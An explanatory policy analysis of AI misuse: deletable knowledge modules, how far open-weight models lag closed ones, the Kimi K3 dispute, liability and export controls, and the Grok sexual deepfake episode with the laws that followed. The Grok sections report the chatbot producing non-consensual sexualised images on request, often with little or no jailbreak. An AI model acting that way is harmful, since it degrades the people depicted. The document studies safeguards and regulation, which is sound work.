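Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run. The company AE Studio carried out the research with Anthropic.

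A method called GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works in the usual way. When the text is about virology, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training updates mostly or only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted laboratories.

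In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of it nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed. The removal also held up about as well as filtering against retraining meant to restore the knowledge. When an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, was put to the same test, the knowledge came back almost completely. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

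GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. When a filter misses sensitive text, the whole model learns from it, whereas with GRAM the relevant module still absorbed much of that text. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this may be the method's main advantage.

Nobody has tried deleting a subject from a leading model's knowledge. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. It is encouraging that larger models fell further behind on a deleted subject when compared with models of the same size trained on everything. But they still knew more about the subject than smaller models did, and a publisher has to worry about how much a model knows in absolute terms. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with real tasks.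 Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Hacking may be one of these abilities.

### How long does a restriction on closed models last?

If criminals switch to an open model as soon as one is good enough, a restriction on closed models mainly delays them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this delay with an index of general ability. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since the closed model's release. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

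The gap between open and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These figures describe different skills and different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after Barry's estimate. The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release and 93 a month later. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If it had still been the best open model on 16 October, the gap by Raschka's method would have been 176 days, or nearly six months. GLM-5.3 came out in between and may have shortened the gap, but the two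 estimates probably disagree less than they seem to.

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI have made other comparisons:

| Who measured | Open model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
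| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that open models don't always lag further in hacking than in general ability. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag in hacking has shortened.

All these figures may be too low. Companies can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

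How much harm the delay prevents depends on how many people switch. Suppose a new closed model could help with 100 crimes a month, its restrictions stop all of them, and an equally useful open model appears three or six months later. With invented figures, the restrictions would prevent this many crimes in the first year, out of a possible 1,200:

| | Open model after 3 months | Open model after 6 months |
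|---|---|---|
| 90% of misusers switch to it | 390 | 660 |
| 50% of misusers switch to it | 750 | 900 |

In the top left case, the restrictions prevent 300 crimes before the open model appears and only 10 a month afterwards. People who won't bother to switch to the open model matter as much as the lag before it appears, because the restrictions continue to stop them afterwards. Most skilled hackers would switch, but an impulsive teenager might not, though an app maker can switch for him.

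Defenders can also use the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. That head start helps only people who install the repairs in time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

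### Marginal risk as the test for release

Publishing a dangerous model adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one. The danger a release adds, or its marginal risk, is therefore a better guide to whether the release is safe than the model's ability alone. Anthropic proposed the same standard for judging jailbreaks.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report comparing the risks of models with widely available weights to those of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence and be ready to act.

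The lag has hardly changed since then. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out that same month, was 71 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a model two or three months behind the best can do far more now than in 2024, so evidence from that year is of little use for judging the risk of publishing one today.

General ability is also a poor guide to marginal risk. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open models had already made it pointless to debate limits on closed ones. The next month, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved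 it on an average of 20 tasks. On this evidence, Kimi K3 added little for a serious hacker.

That conclusion held for about a month. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI later judged it the most capable open model for hacking. A delay does far less harm than a mistaken release, which nobody can undo, but two weeks of work on safeguards achieves little if users can remove them.

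The test can miss cumulative harm when developers apply it one release at a time. Suppose each of ten successive open models enables 5% more harm than the one before. Each developer can fairly say that its model added only a little, but the tenth model enables 63% more harm than the original baseline. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the baseline from a fixed date, or by setting a level of danger that no open model may exceed.

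An open model can increase harm by making attacks cheaper, even if it is no more skilled than existing models. On AISI's simulated company network, a long attack attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Publishing weights also has benefits. An open model helped Hugging Face after its break-in, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

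### The dispute over Kimi K3

These questions became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Within a day of the announcement, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for building websites. The Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models, including sanctions on companies it suspected of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

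Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter on 24 July urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). They argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

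Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, he argued, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
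- act against distillation on an industrial scale;
- require safety tests, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The first two would lengthen the lag. Amodei thinks distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. The third would apply the marginal-risk question to each model and exempt weaker ones, such as those from universities and start-ups.

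He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not about defence. He fears that in biology an attacker might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' claim is more plausible for software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Neither side can settle the question for every subject, which is a good reason to test models subject by subject.

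In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the journalist Mike Masnick (2026) objects that the company wants to "ban everything that makes them good". He expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as the free operating system Linux did, so he thinks American restrictions would leave the world building on foreign models. He also rejects the idea that distillation, in which a model learns from another's answers, is theft. He says it is much like Anthropic training its models on other people's books.

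Masnick also doubts the accusation that Moonshot AI distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5. The timing supports his doubt, because the June suspension had limited public access to Fable 5 to only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The company could still have used earlier models.

The more serious charge is that safety rules would protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has called this regulatory capture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American companies from competition, though he denies that this is his aim. Companies on the other side also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model and would lose sales under Amodei's first proposal. A company's motives are a reason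 to check its evidence, but they don't show whether the evidence is wrong.

The effect of mandatory testing depends on how officials design the test. If they tested each model with its safeguards in place, an open model might pass and then lose them a day after release. If they removed the safeguards first, a closed model with dangerous abilities would also fail, although its classifiers might make it reasonably safe. It would be sensible to test each model in the form that misusers could get, which for an open model means without refusals. A highly capable open model could then pass only if it lacked the dangerous knowledge, so a rule that treats all models alike could in practice forbid publishing the most capable ones. Supporters of mandatory testing should openly accept that possibility, which also makes research on filtering and deletable modules much more valuable to publishers.

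### Can liability reach a publisher?

A victim who sues the publisher of an open model faces the usual difficulty that someone else committed the crime. The publisher can also argue that the user altered the model. American product law often excuses a maker when someone substantially changes a product after its release. But many courts still hold the maker responsible if it could have foreseen the change, and a publisher can easily foresee that some users will remove a model's refusals.

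Even if claims over misuse succeeded, they might not make publishers more careful. A company that runs a closed model can add classifiers or raise its prices to cover claims. A publisher that offers free downloads can do neither, and it cannot fix copies already downloaded. If courts made it pay for misuse, it would probably stop publishing its most capable models.

Someone else may have removed the safeguards or trained the model for a harmful purpose. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider who should be responsible when one party modifies a model that another built. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developer to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary because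 the people who modify models are numerous and spread around the world. They would add duties for people who modify models only where those people can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Someone who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards may be anonymous and have no money, so suing him would involve the same problems as suing the fraudster.

Foreign publishers are even harder to hold accountable. An American court would first need authority over the company, and a victim who won would then have to collect the money. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. A Chinese company that sells services in the United States may have assets there that a court could seize, but one that only posts files online may have none.

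Strict American liability would therefore fall mainly on American publishers. If it had deterred Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers would have lost very little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure, but honest users who want an American open model would have lost the best one.

### Can export controls?

American export controls have so far restrained closed models more than open ones. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule did not cover open weights, in keeping with a general principle that export law doesn't control technology anyone can already obtain. The Trump administration announced in May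 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The June order against Fable 5 took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the model itself. A similar order against GLM-5.3 could not have recalled the published copies, and there would have been no American company to obey it.

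The United States could require a licence before an American company publishes weights, but a court might treat that as a prior restraint on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the constitution protects source code. That protection might not extend to weights, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights.

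Controls on chips act earlier, because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips will take longer to train its next model, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. The US government can also put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. Neither measure affects weights those companies have already released.

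China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights. According to Uren, Beijing was considering its own export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. CNAS reports that the day after the Kimi K3 announcement, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the technology secure. Amodei believes the two countries might agree to test whether models help with biological weapons, because preventing such attacks is in China's interest too. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since both governments do it themselves.

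## What happened when both were tried against sexual deepfakes?

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual situation. People can make one with a "nudify" app. Governments have made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, and in some places to create them. They have also begun to require AI companies to prevent their tools from making them. Much of the new pressure on companies came from an episode on the social media platform X at the end of 2025.

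### What Grok allowed

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns X and makes the chatbot Grok. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph on X and ask Grok's public account to alter it. Grok then posted the result where anyone could see it.

In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website. During December, more and more people on X asked Grok's public account to undress women in images or put them in bikinis. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that simple requests worked without a jailbreak. In its sample, 95% of the messages that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts.

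Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Some of the women pictured were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users.

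### From threatening users to restricting the tool

X first relied on the threat of punishment. On 3 January 2026, it said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, including account suspensions and possible legal action. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement announced no change to Grok. More than a week later, a legal scholar wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that it was unclear whether X had acted against any users.

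This threat had an unusual advantage because the requests were public and each came from a named account. But there were far too many offenders to prosecute. Even if each had made 100 of the sexualised images, there would have been about 18,000 offenders. The threat also covered only illegal content, and many of the images showed women in bikinis, which is legal in many places.

Around 8 January, X began to restrict the tool by limiting image generation on the public account to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called this "insulting" and "not effective". AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the ability. A paywall makes misuse more expensive, and a payment record makes a user easier to identify, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay.

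On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private.

### What regulators and courts did

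French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, followed by the British media regulator Ofcom on 12 January and California's attorney general two days later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but restored access within weeks, after X promised better safeguards. On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. French police searched X's Paris offices the following week.

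X announced its main restriction when several of the investigations had barely begun, which suggests that it was responding to the threat of penalties, bans and bad publicity. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open, according to TechSpot.

Victims also went to court. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her. Her case differs from a fraud victim's suit against a chatbot's developer because the company's own account posted many of the Grok pictures, which makes it harder for xAI to describe itself as a mere host of other people's content.

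### How much did the restrictions change?

Researchers counted the images in different ways:

| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | All posted in the nine days before 31 December | 311,762 images of every kind |
| Conger and colleagues | All posted from 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 chosen at random from late December to early January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
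| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | About half showed people in minimal clothing |
| AI Forensics | Images from 13 and 14 January | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |

The two estimates of the total differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find sexualised pictures of women among 525,000 images, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, also counted men and children, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither group could tell whether the people pictured had consented, so the totals may include pictures that people requested of themselves.

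The centre also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, extrapolating from 101 such images in its sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and software or reviewers may also misjudge a person's age.

AI Forensics' two measurements are the best evidence that the restrictions worked. Before the paywall, verified accounts, most of which are paid, made 22% of the images. Suppose Grok was making 1,000 images an hour, about 500 of them showing people in minimal clothing. If only verified users remained and they kept up their earlier pace, the total would fall to 220. If under 10% of those showed people in minimal clothing, there would be fewer than 22 such images an hour, a drop of more than 95%.

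But the timing makes it hard to credit the drop to any one measure. The share had already fallen below 10% on 13 and 14 January, when X was just announcing its ban on revealing edits. X may have added filters quietly before it announced them. Users may also have lost interest, or become afraid as governments opened investigations. The first sample ended on 1 January, early in the surge, so it doesn't show what users were requesting just before the paywall.

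For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people after X had announced the restrictions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to a summary by Malwarebytes. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. In many cases the reporters had told Grok that the person did not consent or would be humiliated. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so adequate safeguards were evidently possible.

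The reporters' results are consistent with AI Forensics' count because X had restricted what Grok posted in public much more than what it made in private. Strangers therefore saw fewer of the images, but a person who wanted one to torment a classmate could still get it.

### Laws against making and sharing the images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate deepfake of an identifiable person online. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent, that the picture looks real to a reasonable person, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such a deepfake is also a crime.

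The law does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most bikini pictures. The law may also be hard to apply to a user who asks Grok for an image, because Grok's account, not the user's, publishes the result.

The second part of the act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026, four months after the surge on X. The duty helps even when nobody can identify the culprit. But the victim has to discover the image first, and 48 hours is long enough for a whole school to see it. Civil liberties groups also worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures without checking, since they risk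 a penalty only for leaving an image up.

Most American states have laws against intimate deepfakes, and some let victims sue. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims a federal right to sue the people responsible, but the bill also had to pass the House.

English law goes further. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating one of an adult, or asking someone else to, also became a crime in February 2026. The definition of an intimate image covers pictures of people in underwear. Criminalising creation lets police act before a picture spreads, but they will seldom learn of one that never leaves someone's phone.

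### The first sentences

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He used more than 100 AI models on his phone to make over 700 illegal images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September.

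The TAKE IT DOWN Act can account for only a small part of that sentence. The forgery charge, which was for images of adults, carries at most two years, while the child abuse charge alone carries up to 20. Strahler had also threatened his victims. Prosecutors could have sent him to prison for many years without the Act, but it gave them a charge that fitted the fake images of adult women.

Older laws on child abuse images have produced other long sentences. The US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports that a Utah man was imprisoned for possessing digitally altered images of children on his phone. In October 2024, a court in England sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, which he sold to people who often knew the children.

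We can learn little from these cases about how the law treats a teenager who makes one fake nude, because they involved long campaigns, threats or a business. There are also too few of them to show whether the new offences deter anyone. A better test would compare how often students report deepfakes in places that introduced these offences at different times.

### How often can police identify the culprit?

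Many people who make sexual deepfakes know their victims, which helps the police identify suspects. South Korean police recorded about 1,200 cases in 2024 and caught nearly 700 suspects, about 80% of them teenagers. That is more than one suspect for every two cases, compared with one charge for every 222 recorded frauds in England and Wales. The difference is very large, though the comparison makes the Korean police look more effective than they are, because a suspect has not necessarily been charged and many victims never report the crime.

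Offenders also make themselves easier to catch when they contact their victims. Court Watch quotes a message from the Strahler case demanding that a woman send nude pictures to make the harassment stop. Blackmail requires a way for the victim to reply, which investigators can try to trace. Nelson was caught after he offered to make images for an undercover police officer.

Identifying the culprit doesn't guarantee a response. In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two teenage boys over 347 sexual images and videos of 60 people, most of them students at the boys' school. The school had received a tip about one of the boys through a state hotline more than a year earlier but had not told the police. Teachers could probably have made the threat of punishment more effective by acting on that tip than the legislature could have by doubling the sentence.

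Strangers are harder to catch than people the victim knows. Someone who posts a deepfake of an actress on an anonymous forum may never contact her, and none of her friends will recognise him.

### The European ban

The European Union aimed its ban on nudification systems mainly at the tools. Negotiators agreed on it after the outrage over Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The text, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers two kinds of system:

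- those intended to make intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material;
- those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

A nudify app belongs in the first group. A general image generator could fall into the second if its safeguards were weak. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law's explanatory passages, list options such as filtered training data, refusal training and classifiers. Under the recitals, safeguards should match the best current practice and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of harmful images, but the law does not require them to be perfect. Companies must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

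A regulator applying this standard could compare companies, as the Reuters reporters did when three other chatbots refused the requests they had given Grok.

However, the ban covers only realistic images that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, and its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that do neither. It would therefore still allow most of the bikini edits that humiliated their victims and provoked the outrage, although other laws may cover them. A broader ban would also have affected clothing shops that let customers see themselves in swimwear.

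The ban may also not apply to a teenager who makes sexual deepfakes. It prohibits a "deployer" from using an AI system to make them, but the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate would normally fall under national criminal law instead. The ban would protect the classmate mainly by making the app harder to find.

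Fines may not deter small app makers. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, not the higher. An app maker with €1 million in annual sales would face a fine of at most €70,000, which it could treat as a business cost. An order to take the app off the market is a more serious threat, if authorities can find the owner or persuade app stores, web hosts and payment companies to stop serving the app.

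It is too early to say whether the ban works, since it took effect only on 2 December 2026. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Other action against the tools

Britain has aimed at a narrower group of tools. In its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, the government proposed making it a crime to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. This would let police arrest someone who has built such a tool before they can prove that he made an image with it. Ministers later added a way for approved testers to check whether ordinary models can produce these images, because trying to produce one could otherwise be a crime. The European ban has a similar exception.

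Officials can also sue under existing law to shut down the tools. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The city did not have to identify any users. But some operators were abroad or hard to identify, and a site that blocks California may still be available elsewhere.

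Companies that provide services to these sites can sometimes close them faster than a court can. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, shut down in 2025 after losing an essential service provider. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite.

### Speed, reach and displacement

Restrictions worked much faster than prosecution. X changed Grok within about two weeks of the surge, whereas the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came 16 months after the Act became law. Even two weeks was slow for a tool that produced an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If xAI had refused these requests from the start, as its competitors did, most of the images would not exist.

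A restriction on a popular service can also affect people who would not look for a specialised tool. Grok was built into a platform with hundreds of millions of users, who could make an image with one public reply. Many people probably joined in because it was easy and others were doing it. They may have stopped when it became harder, though nobody has tracked what they did next.

Committed offenders had plenty of alternatives. Strahler used more than 100 models, which suggests that shutting down any one of them would hardly have slowed him. Indicator reported that Telegram users exchanged tips for getting sexual images out of AI tools. In March, the research group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI images on X went far beyond those Grok made. People can also run downloadable image models on their own computers, where neither X's filters nor an app store's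 rules apply.

None of the published counts measures how many people moved elsewhere. A fall in images on Grok's public account could mean that people stopped making them, moved to its private app or switched to another tool. To tell which happened, researchers would need data from the same weeks on visits to nudification sites, searches for those sites and reports from victims.

They would also need to separate the effects of measures that came within twelve days of one another: X's threat to punish users, the paywall, new filters, investigations and two national blocks. X's records could help. If people kept asking for sexualised images after 14 January and Grok refused them, the restriction caused the fall. If people mostly stopped asking, fear of punishment, bad publicity or boredom may have mattered more.

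## Which harms suit which approach?

Restrictions worked faster than prosecution against sexual deepfakes, but they may not be the better choice for every kind of misuse. A request to undress a woman in a photograph usually shows what the user wants, while a request for a fraudulent email may look just like a request for an honest one. A fraud victim can also get her money back.

### Six tests

Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions justified when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction spares most honest users. Six more specific tests follow from these conditions:

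- How large is the worst harm? A court can make someone pay for a small loss, but nobody could pay for a pandemic.
- Can anyone undo it? A bank can return stolen money. Nobody can bring back the dead, so a remedy that comes afterwards is worth much less.
- Can the threat of punishment deter the offenders? It may deter a teenager who fears his parents, but not an attacker who expects to die.
- Can investigators trace them? A threat means little to someone whom the police will never identify.
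- Can a developer recognise misuse from the request? If not, a restriction will block many honest people, and it may be better to wait until someone's actions show what he intends.
- How much does AI add to what the offender could already do? If he can get the same help from a search engine, blocking the chatbot will achieve little.

The case for acting in advance is strong when the harm would be large and permanent and nobody can deter or trace the people who would cause it. But a restriction works only if it detects the misuse and withholds something the offender can't easily get elsewhere.

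### Two harms with the same expected cost

Suppose criminals use AI for 100,000 frauds a year, and each costs its victim $1,000. The total harm is $100 million a year. Suppose AI also creates a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a biological attack that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is also $100 million a year.

A filter against either harm costs $40 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users. It prevents half of the harm, which would save $50 million on average, so it seems worthwhile in both cases.

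But fraud has a cheaper remedy. If the law made banks refund victims, banks would have a reason to delay suspicious payments. Suppose these delays cost $10 million and stopped 40% of the frauds. The remaining frauds would do $60 million of harm. A filter that stopped half of them would save $30 million, which is less than the filter would cost. Banks would refund the victims of any frauds that still succeeded.

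Nothing similar exists for the biological attack. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damage, so its expected bill would be $5 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer only $2.5 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $40 million on the filter, even though society would gain from it.

This conclusion depends on the 1 in 20,000 chance, which is invented. If the true chance were ten times lower, the filter would save only $5 million a year, less than it costs. An insurer can estimate the risk of fraud by counting claims, but twenty years without a biological attack would barely help us estimate the risk of one. A record like that would be 99.9% likely if the annual chance were 1 in 20,000 and 99% likely if it were 1 in 2,000.

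Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past experience and may never have thought of some catastrophes. The paper proposes developing detailed scenarios before assigning probabilities.

### Fraud and impersonation

AI mainly reduces the work needed to commit fraud. Anderljung and Hazell describe SNAP_R, a 2018 system that wrote phishing tweets tailored to each target. In a small experiment, it worked much faster than a person and got a similar share of people to click. Today's models write far better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

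Police seldom find the fraudster, but someone else can often repay the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into paying a fraudster. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to watch for suspicious transfers.

Chatbot filters are bad at stopping fraud, because the words of a request rarely reveal it. Voice cloning is an exception, because a company can ask the speaker to read out a new sentence before it copies the voice. This takes an honest customer a minute and may stop someone who has only an old recording. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed.

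### Harassment and defamation

Harassers often know their victims, which makes them easier to find than fraudsters. In January 2024, a recording spread that seemed to capture the principal of a high school near Baltimore making racist remarks. Detectives concluded that the recording was fake and linked the school's athletic director to the email account that had first sent it. In 2025 he accepted a plea deal that included four months in jail.

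A developer could not easily have prevented this by checking the script, since an offensive speech might have been written for a play. Defamation is even harder to recognise, because it depends on whether a statement is true. Punishment and lawsuits therefore suit most harassment and defamation, though a correction seldom reaches everyone who believed the lie.

Developers can make culprits easier to identify. Anderljung and Hazell describe a technique that gives each copy of an image model its own fingerprint, so investigators can link a picture to the user who had that copy. Sexual deepfakes need stronger restrictions because the harm lasts and the request often reveals the misuse.

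### Cyberattack

The worst cyberattacks do enormous damage. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that Western governments blamed on the Russian military, cost companies around the world about $10 billion. Victims can restore files from backups, but they can't make stolen medical records secret again. Many attackers work for governments or live in countries that won't extradite them.

Attackers now use AI at every stage of a cyberattack. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises data on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was writing malware and other attack tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did. The data cover only the users Anthropic caught, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

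In September 2026, Anthropic said that elaborate attacks no longer required sophisticated skills and that even one person could now pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. The company chose its published cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

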